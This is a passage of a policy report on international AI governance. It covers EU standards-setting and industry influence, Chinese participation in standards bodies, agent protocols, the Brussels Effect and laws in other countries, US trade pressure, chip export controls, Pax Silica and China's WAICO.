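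The Commission has not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models, so developers of frontier models have none to follow. The European Parliamentary Research Service points out that the Commission's Code of Practice cannot provide a presumption of conformity. The developer of a frontier chatbot would gain little from EN 18286 unless it also sold high-risk systems.

### Industry's role in the European committee

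The transparency group Corporate Europe Observatory objects to private bodies writing the standards for the AI Act. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) found that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted came from companies or consultancies. Standards for toys or lifts mostly concern physical safety, but the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, and a committee that defines acceptable bias in hiring software is making a political choice. Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, told Euronews (2025) that delegating such policy to a private body was "deeply problematic".

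In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission answered that transparency is one of the WTO's principles for standard-setting and that CEN-CENELEC reminds participants of its code of conduct at every meeting. This was a weak answer to a complaint about missing minutes. CEO took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions.

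The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, ruled on 25 November 2026 that there was no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the standards bodies and reviews the substance of each standard before approving it (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she urged the Commission to press the bodies to be more open. In an earlier letter, she had noted complaints that the public could not see the agendas and minutes of JTC 21, and called this significant because harmonised standards form part of EU law.

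Groups outside industry do take part. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning and pushed for clear requirements. A corporate majority is hard to avoid, because companies employ most of the people who know how to build these systems. The 55% figure shows who took part. The missing minutes and successive drafts matter more, because without them outsiders cannot tell whether the companies used their numbers to weaken the text.

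### Counting Chinese participation

Western worries about Chinese power in standards bodies rest on similar counts. The most detailed comes from the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024). The centre, an Australian think tank, used annual reports, archived web pages and institutional data covering more than two decades. It counted which countries took part in committees at ISO and IEC, and which held the posts of secretariat (the country that runs a committee) or convenor. It also cites a separate study of the ITU. China's numbers rose on almost every measure:

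| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese leadership posts at ISO | 21 (1998) | 373 (2023) |
| ISO committees in which China is a full participant | 465 (2005) | 763 (2024) |
| Chinese secretariats at IEC | 6 (2012) | 15 (2024) |
| Chinese companies' share of contributions to ITU telecommunications standards | 4% (2002) | 55% (2021) |

These figures look less dramatic beside those of other countries. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, still held 84% of the leadership posts at ISO in 2023. Germany had 38 secretariats at IEC and the United States had 27. China also has fewer posts than its patents and scientific papers would predict, while European countries have more. However, Chinese subsidies may inflate the number of patents.

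Clingendael updated the ISO figures to March 2025 and found that China took part in 778 committees, more than any other country. China held 90 secretariats, which Clingendael ranks second in its text but third in its table, behind Germany with 134 and the United States with 92. The United States took part in only 562 committees, so it led a larger share of those it joined than China did.

None of these counts is specific to AI. The best AI-specific figures come from the Chinese committee's December 2025 meeting. According to SESEC, over 100 Chinese experts were registered in the international subcommittee SC 42. They convened two of its five working groups, on data and on computational methods, and had led six published documents, with five more under way.

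Only two of the six are full international standards, one on data quality and one on a design for knowledge engineering. Two are technical specifications, which need less agreement, and two are technical reports, which contain no requirements. SC 42 had published more than 30 documents by then. China is an important member but does not dominate the committee.

### Whether seats amount to influence

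A country has influence over a standard if the text would have been different without that country's involvement. Seats and proposals are poor measures of influence, because a convenor is supposed to be neutral and a delegation can submit dozens of proposals that everyone else rejects. The best evidence would come from comparing drafts, comments and votes with the published text, but ISO and IEC do not publish enough of these records for that. The United States Studies Centre recommends that they publish more.

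Counting experts by nationality can also mislead, because a count by employer might show a quite different balance of power. An American company with offices in London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney could pay for experts in several national delegations at once, and Chinese companies such as Huawei have hired experienced Western specialists to represent them.

In 2021 the United States, through NIST, commissioned a survey of American industry about Chinese behaviour in standards bodies. According to the United States Studies Centre, respondents thought that ISO and IEC had robust rules and that Chinese participants had gained very little effective influence there, despite being much more active. This result is fairly persuasive because American companies had good reason to complain about Chinese rivals. But the survey predates the rush to write standards for generative AI.

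Participants were more worried about the ITU. They said its committees were swamped by low-quality proposals and lacked rigorous procedures. The Chinese government probably encourages these proposals, since central and regional authorities pay companies that lead the development of standards. Clingendael reports that practitioners complain these payments reward quantity over quality. It also reports that China can sometimes persuade other countries to vote with it, although the rules forbid members from coordinating their votes. European countries tend to vote differently from one another.

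One AI project suggests that China cannot write whatever it wants into an international text, even when it leads the work. China leads work on ISO/IEC TS 25568, the international specification on the risks of generative AI. Experts from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud are helping to write it and are also the main drafters of a proposed Chinese standard on the same subject. At the December meeting, an Alibaba expert said the Chinese version would borrow the international framework, but the technical details were unlikely to work in China without substantial changes. Many of the Chinese experts wanted to publish the Chinese version first. If China could put its preferences into the international text, it would have less need for a separate one. But its experts may not have tried, because other countries would never accept requirements about "core socialist values".

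On this evidence, Chinese participants have some influence over which subjects SC 42 takes up and how it frames them, especially in data and computational methods, but there is little sign that they can push through requirements other members oppose. They appear to be stronger in the ITU.

### American policy

The Biden administration's 2023 standards strategy left private industry in the lead but called for more involvement from both companies and government. A 2024 implementation plan promised incentives for taking part. The Trump administration has been more openly suspicious of international bodies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complained that some of them promoted burdensome regulation and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told officials to counter this influence.

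China published its own plan three days later. According to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), the Chinese government wants to write AI standards through the ITU, ISO and IEC, and supports more dialogue among national standards bodies. China has good reason to favor these institutions because its participation in them has grown while U.S. participation has declined.

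American security policy has sometimes made it harder for American experts to take part in standards meetings. After the Commerce Department restricted dealings with Huawei in 2019, some companies stayed away from meetings that Huawei attended because they feared sharing technical information would break the law. The department issued an exemption in June 2020 and later widened it. In 2024, the United States Studies Centre was still asking governments to tell experts more clearly what they may discuss.

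A smaller presence at ISO may matter less to the United States than to other countries, because American companies often set standards without going through a formal standards body.

### Protocols for AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by using other software, such as a calendar, a database or another agent. The programs need a protocol, an agreed format for their messages, to work together. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets an agent discover and use the tools a program offers. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google soon followed. In April 2025 Google published Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents. The Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts shared software projects, has since taken over both protocols, and no national standards body voted on either.

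Protocols can win in this way because each new user makes them more useful to the next. Companies that build booking tools will support the protocol most agents use, and companies that build agents will support the one most tools use. Governments have found such choices hard to reverse. In the 1980s ISO developed a family of network protocols called OSI, and from 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy products that supported it. But universities and companies were already using TCP/IP, on which the internet still runs, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

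China is writing its own documents on agents. SESEC lists nine, all GB/Z guidance, and seven form a series on connecting agents. The series overlaps with A2A on topics such as how agents find and communicate with one another, and with MCP on topics such as how they use tools. It also includes an identity code for each agent and a system for managing identities. Experts at the December meeting said that, after trials, the documents could become voluntary standards or, if necessary, mandatory ones.

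Chinese companies have not waited for these documents. Alibaba already supports MCP on its cloud platform. According to SESEC, it also reported on agent work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) during a meeting on international AI standards in Beijing in April 2026. Participants in the IETF, which maintains many of the internet's core protocols, join as individuals and decide by rough consensus instead of national votes, so a government cannot win decisions there by gathering votes from friendly countries.

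The US government is also leaving most of the drafting to industry, including in an initiative on agent standards that NIST began in February 2026. If developers everywhere keep using MCP and A2A, the Chinese documents may end up describing the same methods. The identity code is the part most likely to differ. Companies have no strong commercial reason to adopt a Chinese code abroad, but the Chinese government might want one at home to trace what agents do, and could require it whatever protocol other countries use.

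### Contact between European and Chinese standardisers

European and Chinese standardisers still meet regularly. In July 2026 the chair of JTC 21, Sebastian Hallensleben, spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and European representatives held talks with CESI and the Chinese AI committee. CEN-CENELEC reports that they discussed each other's regulations and possible cooperation on testing and on methods for writing standards. It does not mention any agreement to accept each other's tests or certificates.

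China and Europe share some source material for their standards. China's standard for grading risk management, GB/T 46347, draws on an international guide, ISO/IEC 23894, which Europe adopted as a standard of its own in 2024. SESEC thinks a company could build one risk-management process to serve both the Chinese assessment and the AI Act. This is plausible for basic tasks such as identifying and recording risks, but SESEC's job is to promote cooperation, so it may overstate the overlap. JTC 21 had not finished its risk-management standard for the AI Act by October 2026, so nobody can yet check how much of the work would count in both places.

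## The Brussels Effect and whether EU rules spread abroad

EU rules can reach other countries without any standards body voting on them. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels Effect in 2012. Firms may apply EU rules worldwide (the de facto form), or other states may copy them into their own law (the de jure form). The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, produced both. In 2018 Microsoft gave customers everywhere the law's main rights, such as the right to see and delete their data, and Brazil passed a data protection law that closely resembles the GDPR.

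The Brussels Effect is easy to confuse with the ordinary reach of EU law. A Californian company that sells hiring software in Germany will have to obey the AI Act there, and so will one whose software runs in California but ranks applicants for a job in Berlin. Both are examples of the law's ordinary reach. The Brussels Effect would occur if either company also gave employers in Texas the version it had built for Germany.

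### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford expects companies to apply EU rules worldwide when five conditions hold:

1. The EU market is too valuable to give up.
2. The EU has the staff, expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules.
3. Its rules are stricter than other countries', so a product that meets them is usually legal elsewhere too.
4. The targets of the rules cannot leave. A bank can move its trading desk to New York to avoid a tax, but European consumers stay where they are.
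5. Selling one version everywhere costs less than making a separate one for the EU.

The size of the EU market favours a Brussels Effect in the rules for frontier models, hiring tools and chatbot content, but regulatory capacity is uneven. The Commission has strong but largely untested powers over frontier models, while national authorities, some of which were slow to start work, will oversee most hiring tools. Rules on what a chatbot may say or show come from both the EU and its member states. For example, the AI Act sets the labelling rules, while German law makes Holocaust denial a crime.

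The EU's duties for hiring tools will be among the strictest anywhere, but they do not apply until December 2027, so companies have few compliance practices to extend to other countries yet. The EU's written requirements for frontier developers also go further than those of other governments, though California has some of the same requirements. Content rules fit the third condition badly because they differ in what they restrict, so they cannot simply be ranked from lax to strict. For example, making a chatbot comply with China's rules on political content does not help it satisfy a German regulator.

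The fourth condition holds fairly well for all three products. The jobs and the applicants are in Europe, and so are the chatbot's users. A developer can train a frontier model anywhere, but the AI Act applies once the developer offers it in the EU, so moving the data centre abroad does not avoid the law.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adapts this condition to include demand. If compliance makes a product more expensive or worse, European customers may stop buying it, which gives the company less reason to make a compliant version. An employer that finds hiring software too expensive, for example, can go back to reading applications by hand. The Commission estimated that its original proposal would add 6 to 10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%.

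Most of the disagreement is about the fifth condition, that companies cannot easily offer different versions of a product in different markets. Content rules are the easiest to follow in some countries and not others, because a company can filter answers by the user's location. In January 2026, after the chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, the social network X blocked some edits worldwide but blocked other images only in countries where they are illegal. Several governments had complained, so it is not clear that the EU caused the worldwide restriction.

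For the other two products, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises two opposing arguments. Christoph thinks AI compliance is easier to split than GDPR compliance was. Companies that rebuilt their data systems to satisfy the GDPR had no economic reason to keep a weaker system for other countries, but an AI provider can sell the same trained model everywhere and give the full documentation only to Europeans. Iradukunda points out that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so companies that signed the Code will follow it worldwide.

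Companies have reason to apply some EU duties worldwide and others only in Europe. The maker of a hiring tool can easily write a longer manual for German customers than for Texan ones. But if it has to retrain the tool to stop it marking down women, it has little reason to keep selling the biased version elsewhere. A frontier developer can send its risk report only to Brussels, but securing its model's parameters against theft only in Europe would leave them exposed elsewhere. Even when a developer follows the EU's Code of Practice everywhere, the EU may not be the cause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before the Code existed, and California now requires one.

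### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have shown several times that they can treat Europe separately:

- Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after questions from the Irish data protection regulator.
- Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features because of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). They reached European iPhones about five months after American ones.
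- Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024 under a licence that denies the image-reading versions to people and companies based in the EU, although Europeans may use products that others build with them.

Microsoft also delayed its assistant in Europe, which ITIF blames on the DMA. None of these companies was reacting mainly to the AI Act. The delays are also weaker evidence than they look, because Google and Apple eventually sold Europeans much the same product as everyone else. Meta's licence creates a more lasting division between customers, but it doesn't change the model. The cases do show that a large company can do without European users for a few months, which gives it time to bargain.

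### The predictions of 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast three months before ChatGPT's release, when the AI Act was still a proposal. They tentatively expected both forms of the Brussels Effect for parts of the Act. Outside the EU, companies would also sell EU-compliant medical devices and some EU-compliant software for managing workers. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this less likely for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional. Countries that trade heavily with the EU would be the most likely to copy its rules, and China would be more likely to do so than the United States. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published the same year, forecast only a limited effect.

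Nobody can test the main prediction yet because the EU has postponed the duties it concerns, and the evidence about companies is thin. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that chatbot providers still use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies. Only the French company Mistral explicitly mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document. But privacy policies are a poor measure of the Act's influence, because the Act is about AI safety.

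*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites a more encouraging analysis by the Thomson Reuters Foundation. In a sample of almost 3,000 companies, nearly half of those that mentioned the AI Act in their disclosures were headquartered outside the EU, most often in the United States. Many of them presumably sell in Europe and would have to obey the Act there anyway. The figure does not show whether they also follow the Act for customers at home, which would be much stronger evidence of a Brussels Effect.

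The prediction about China has proved largely wrong. The Chinese government wrote its own rules for generative AI, and its labelling rules took effect almost a year before the EU's. By contrast, Colorado's legislature passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 that resembles the AI Act more closely than anything in China does. Siegmann and Anderljung had better reason to doubt that China's rules would spread through companies' products, since companies were already making separate versions for the Chinese market.

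### Laws in South Korea, Japan, Vietnam and Brazil

Siegmann and Anderljung discuss several reasons a government might copy an EU law: it admires the law, the EU promotes the law in international negotiations, local companies already comply, or the EU rewards copying through trade. But similarity alone is weak evidence of copying, because two governments can also write similar laws when they have the same problem or when both started from the AI principles that the OECD adopted in 2019.

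South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's Act, it requires risk management and human oversight for sensitive uses, including hiring, lending and health care. It also requires labels on AI-generated content and a local representative for large foreign providers. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce the models' risks. But the Korean law bans no uses of AI, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000. Its computing threshold for the largest models is 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's and ten times the EU's. Korean legislators had been introducing AI bills since 2020, before the Commission published its proposal, so the idea of a law was probably their own. They seem more likely to have borrowed the category of sensitive uses from the EU.

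Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 borrows almost nothing from the EU's AI Act. It has no risk categories, bans or fines. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses and give advice. The law's concern with transparency and risks to people's rights more likely comes from the Hiroshima Process than from the EU. The G7 countries agreed to this set of voluntary commitments on advanced AI in 2023, under Japanese leadership.

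Vietnam's law is closer to the European model. The National Assembly passed it in December 2025, and it was the first AI law in the regional bloc ASEAN, according to Control Risks (2026). It sorts AI systems by risk, requires checks on high-risk ones before use, and forbids systems that exploit vulnerable people. Vietnam has had a trade agreement with the EU since 2020, so it fits the prediction that the EU's trading partners would copy its rules. Other parts of the law appear to be Vietnam's own, such as a state fund for AI development and a ban on uses that threaten national security, a term that a one-party state may interpret broadly.

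Brazil's bill would copy the most from the AI Act. It bans systems of "excessive risk", puts duties on high-risk ones and sets extra rules for general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 50 million reais or 2% of turnover in Brazil. The bill goes further than the AI Act by giving people a general right to contest automated decisions and making developers pay for copyrighted training material. Some of this comes from Brazil's data protection law, so EU influence may have come indirectly, through a law that Brazilians now regard as their own. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but it still needed the Chamber of Deputies' approval, and Schwab and colleagues describe Brazil as still legislating in the summer of 2026.

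Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen of the jurisdictions address at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

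CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found even fewer imitators: Peru, which has two AI laws but weak oversight, and Canada and Brazil, which were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was suspended. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), critics of copying EU rules worry that they don't suit the social norms or economies of many developing countries, and that regulators there may be too small to enforce them.

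*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the Brussels Effect with another theory, in which the AI Act is one approach among several and governments learn from one another. The second theory describes the four laws better. Legislators have borrowed risk categories and labelling rules from the EU fairly freely but have been much less willing to borrow the fines.

### American pressure on EU digital rules

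The United States has spent much of Trump's second term trying to get the EU to change its rules. Its main targets are the DMA, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers illegal content on online platforms, and national taxes on digital services. The AI Act comes up less often. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU objected to the draft Code of Practice, but the Commission published the Code in July.

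Trump usually threatens tariffs. In August 2025, he threatened to impose them on countries with "discriminatory" digital rules or taxes and to limit chip sales to those countries, according to The Hill. That December, the US Trade Representative's office said American law also allowed fees or restrictions on foreign services. It named European companies that do well in the United States, including SAP and Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. The same month, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called the American tactics "blackmail" and said the EU's rules were not open to outside negotiation, according to Control Risks.

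The United States and the EU have nonetheless held some negotiations. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying in April 2026 that the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever". Stan's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026) reports that in June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax, one day after the EU ratified its trade deal with the United States. That deal caps American tariffs on most European goods at 15%.

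The dispute escalated in July. On the 21st, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that members of Congress wanted an investigation of the DMA and DSA under Section 301 of a 1974 trade law, which lets the government retaliate against foreign practices it judges unfair. Trump has relied on Section 301 since the Supreme Court struck down many of his earlier tariffs. Two days after the report, the Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own search services and restricting app developers. Greer responded in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire".

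On 24 July, Trump promised to start a Section 301 investigation immediately, according to *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines* (Hallam, 2026). A new investigation would probably take months, according to Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*, which also quotes Ireland's ambassador to Washington as saying of the fine, "We do not discriminate." The Section 301 findings that Greer announced against 14 economies in November concerned excess manufacturing capacity, not digital rules (USTR, 2026). Late that month, EU leaders were openly considering a digital tax, according to a Politico report relayed by Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026).

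### Whether the pressure moved Brussels

The clearest sign that American threats matter is a delay in September 2025. The Hill reports that the EU held off on fining Google while it waited for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars, after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had questioned the decision. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion later the same week, so the pressure seems to have delayed the fine by a few days. The EU made one written concession on digital policy in its trade deal, promising not to charge online services for using telecoms networks, but those charges had only been proposed and were not existing law.

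The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties is a harder case. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* asks whether American deregulation was behind the calls for a pause, and notes that a new Commission had taken office with a commitment to competitiveness and simpler rules. The Commission took office in December 2024, seven weeks before Trump returned to the White House. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had warned in a report that September that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* notes that Draghi also wanted to pause the high-risk rules.

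The choice of what to postpone also suggests that the EU acted for its own reasons. American officials had complained about platform laws and the Code of Practice. The EU delayed rules for hiring software and medical devices, which many European companies make or use. It let its power to fine providers of general-purpose models begin on time, although most of the big providers are American, and it fined Google in the month the delay became law. If Trump's threats had been decisive, American companies would probably have gained more from them. His policies may still have mattered indirectly, because Europeans worry more about falling behind when the United States is loosening its own rules.

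### Whether EU rules hurt Western companies

ITIF supports its complaint about allied regulation by noting that the DMA first applied to five American companies and only one Chinese company. It adds that American companies have paid 83% of all GDPR fines while supplying 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications services. ITIF also cites a RAND study which found that the global market share of language models from China rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1. Silicon Continent reports that American companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, compared with 15 from China and three from the EU, and predicts that the AI Act will widen the gap.

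The fines do show that EU enforcement falls mainly on American companies, but the largest platforms in Europe are mostly American, and the law ties maximum fines to turnover. Imports are also a poor basis for comparison, since companies such as Google and Meta serve Europeans largely through subsidiaries in Ireland. The EU has since extended the DMA to a European company, the Dutch travel site Booking.com. RAND's figures support ITIF's case even less. The jump in the two months after R1 came out was most likely due to R1 itself, and the largest gains were in developing countries, where EU law does not apply. The 2024 model count predates the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

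Defenders of the rules also have an argument that does not depend on competitiveness. The Brussels Times article argues that market forces alone will not make AI trustworthy, because the harms are often hard to see and fall on people with little power to contest them. It would judge the Act by whether those people can find out when a company has used AI on them and challenge the result. The delay means that most people affected by high-risk systems, such as hiring software, will have to wait to find out whether AI was used on them.

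## Technology exports and membership blocs

A country can also end up following foreign rules because of what it buys. If a telecoms company in Indonesia buys Nvidia chips for a new data centre, the American export licence may limit which customers can use them, and the seller may require access logs and forbid Chinese equipment in the building. The company's engineers will then write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and rely on Nvidia for updates. To switch to Huawei chips later, the company would have to rewrite much of that software and retrain its staff.

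A supplier can enforce a licence or a contract directly. It can also make new demands of a customer that depends on it, because leaving would be expensive. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), cut its Chinese ties and accepted security commitments without any Emirati law requiring it to. In December 2023 it said it would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners, and it then sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under commitments backed by the American and Emirati governments.

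Such pressure works less well when a rival sells something good and cheap. The United States also campaigned against Huawei's 5G phone networks, with mixed results, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) by the Berlin think tank GPPi.

### The American chip controls

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to dividing the world into blocs by law. It would have let 18 allies buy advanced chips fairly freely, capped sales to most other countries, and kept the ban on sales to China and other states under American arms embargoes. It would also have controlled exports of some AI models' parameters. Companies and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

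The chip rule of 19 November 2026 formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on parameters, Morrison Foerster reports. But it added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption, so Microsoft could equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for one. The exemption gives American companies a commercial advantage, though officials may simply trust them more.

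The rule's restrictions on Chinese customers continue to apply after the chips are sold. If a Thai operator got a licence for 2,000 Nvidia H100s to serve local banks, then rented most of them to Alibaba two years later, it would need a new licence, because the rule covers changes of use as well as the original export. The operator would still need one if it spread Alibaba's work over several linked data centres, or if it had bought the chips inside a server made outside the United States.

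BIS says the United States still wants the world to adopt its technology for legitimate commercial purposes. Frequent changes to the terms make this harder. In under two years, the United States announced, abandoned and replaced a worldwide export system, and in June 2026 an export control cut off Anthropic's foreign customers from its two best models overnight. Buyers have reason to look for another supplier, but there is not yet a good one for advanced chips because China is short of them itself.

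### The American AI Exports Program

The Commerce Department also runs the American AI Exports Program to sell American AI abroad. Groups of companies assemble ready-made packages that include chips, cloud services, models, cybersecurity and applications. The department invited proposals from April to June 2026 and received 78. GPPi reports that officials said this exceeded expectations, while former officials told Politico it was far fewer than expected.

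In principle, at least 51% of the value of the hardware must be made in the United States, and the models must come from companies that Americans own and control. The hardware requirement could be hard to meet, depending on how officials treat chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan. No company under Chinese control may take part, and no package may include a Chinese open-weight model. Other foreign companies can join, but they need an exemption to be the main supplier of hardware or models, and they can fill that role only in their home country. With an exemption, for example, the French developer Mistral could supply the model for a package sold in France.

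All of these conditions apply to the sellers. A package sold to a ministry in Jakarta would contain no Chinese model, but the published conditions do not stop the ministry from running Alibaba's Qwen on other machines. Any duties on the buyer would come from the chip licences and the contract. The buyer might get cheaper finance, because the selected groups become eligible for government support, and quicker delivery, because those groups get preferential treatment when they apply for export licences.

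GPPi worries that the United States could go further and give a country restricted chips only if it buys the other layers from American companies too. But it doubts that the administration has a coherent plan. The call for proposals names no priority countries and gives no clear criteria for choosing winners. Nvidia and the big cloud companies already sell well abroad, so the government could take credit for deals that would have happened anyway.

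### Pax Silica

In December 2025, the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the declaration of Pax Silica, the State Department's supply-chain initiative, which covers minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The unstated aim is to make the signatories less dependent on China, which refines most of the world's rare earths. Taiwan takes part only as an observer, despite its chip factories.

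The declaration commits its signatories to very little. They say they will cooperate and look for joint projects, but a member that bought all its minerals from China would face no penalty. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank, calls the text a non-binding declaration of intent and finds no new chip policies in it.

The European Commission announced on 25 June 2026 that it had signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU. The Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the decision as part of its own policy of technological sovereignty, which also includes a second Chips Act. European critics thought signing could weaken that sovereignty by giving the United States more say over the EU's export controls and chip policy. France, which has long wanted Europe to rely less on American technology, has not signed in its own name.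 The Netherlands takes part without having signed, and some Dutch officials fear new limits on what the chip-equipment maker ASML can sell to China. The declaration does not require such limits, so the fear makes more sense as a worry about private pressure, since the United States had pressed the Dutch government to restrict ASML's sales for years before Pax Silica existed.

A second document from the same week, the AI Opportunity Statement, is more relevant to AI rules. Its signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says 35 countries and regions signed it. Some reports confuse the two documents. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), for instance, says Pax Silica itself has 35 members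 and calls it a treaty. The Commission's announcement concerns only the supply-chain declaration, which is easier to reconcile with the AI Act.

Individual projects may impose more rules than either text. The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026 and plans a 4,000-acre manufacturing zone in New Clark City. The head of the Philippine agency in charge said in May that the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff, and that his government had refused. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors.

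The group added another document in November, when ten states, including the United States and India, signed a San Francisco Declaration that treats protecting critical supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

### China's open models and its draft export controls

China's main AI export is free open-weight models from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A university in Nairobi can download them without asking permission. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, the Chinese government promised to support open-source communities and to help developing countries build and use AI. The Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) attributes much of the models' appeal to price and thinks the American exports programme was mostly a response to them.

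A free model comes with few rules. DeepSeek published R1 under a standard licence that allows almost any use. Moonshot added one condition to Kimi K2's licence, requiring very large commercial products to display the model's name. A Chinese model may also avoid or slant answers about Chinese politics, because its developer trained it to pass the tests in China. But anyone with the parameters can retrain it. The American company Perplexity did so in February 2025, releasing a version of R1 that answered questions about Tiananmen Square.

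Chinese AI models also create less dependence than chips do. R1 runs on Nvidia hardware, and Microsoft and Amazon offered it on their American clouds within days of its release. A developer that becomes dissatisfied with Qwen can keep using its copy while testing alternatives. Chinese companies gain more influence if users return for each new version, build tools around it, or go on to buy Chinese cloud services and chips. Many users probably return for new versions, but download counts do not show how many buy the services and chips.

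The supply of free models also depends on Chinese policy. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model in a data centre abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or an app. The draft exempts anything already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

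The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and the exemptions support this. Still, the draft would let officials hold back a future model they considered too valuable or too dangerous to publish. A government that has built its services on Qwen could keep the old version but might not get the next one. China proposed this a month before the United States dropped its own unused controls on model parameters.

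### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China has also founded an intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The UN Secretary-General attended, but WAICO is independent of the UN. By November it had 38 founding members, Cao and Sun (2026) report for Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

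WAICO's founding agreement is a treaty, unlike the Pax Silica declaration. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), and China was the first member to ratify. The agreement sets out the organisation's purpose, functions, structure, voting procedures and membership, though a treaty can create an organisation without giving it much power over its members.

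Official accounts of the agreement suggest that WAICO has little power over its members. Sun and Zhou (2026) describe three kinds of work in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*. WAICO will help developing countries with training, joint research and access to AI services. It will match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and encourage shared open-source projects. It will also support the UN's role in governing AI. Sun and Zhou add that joining does not affect a member's dealings with others and places no "unnecessary" limits on its AI development.

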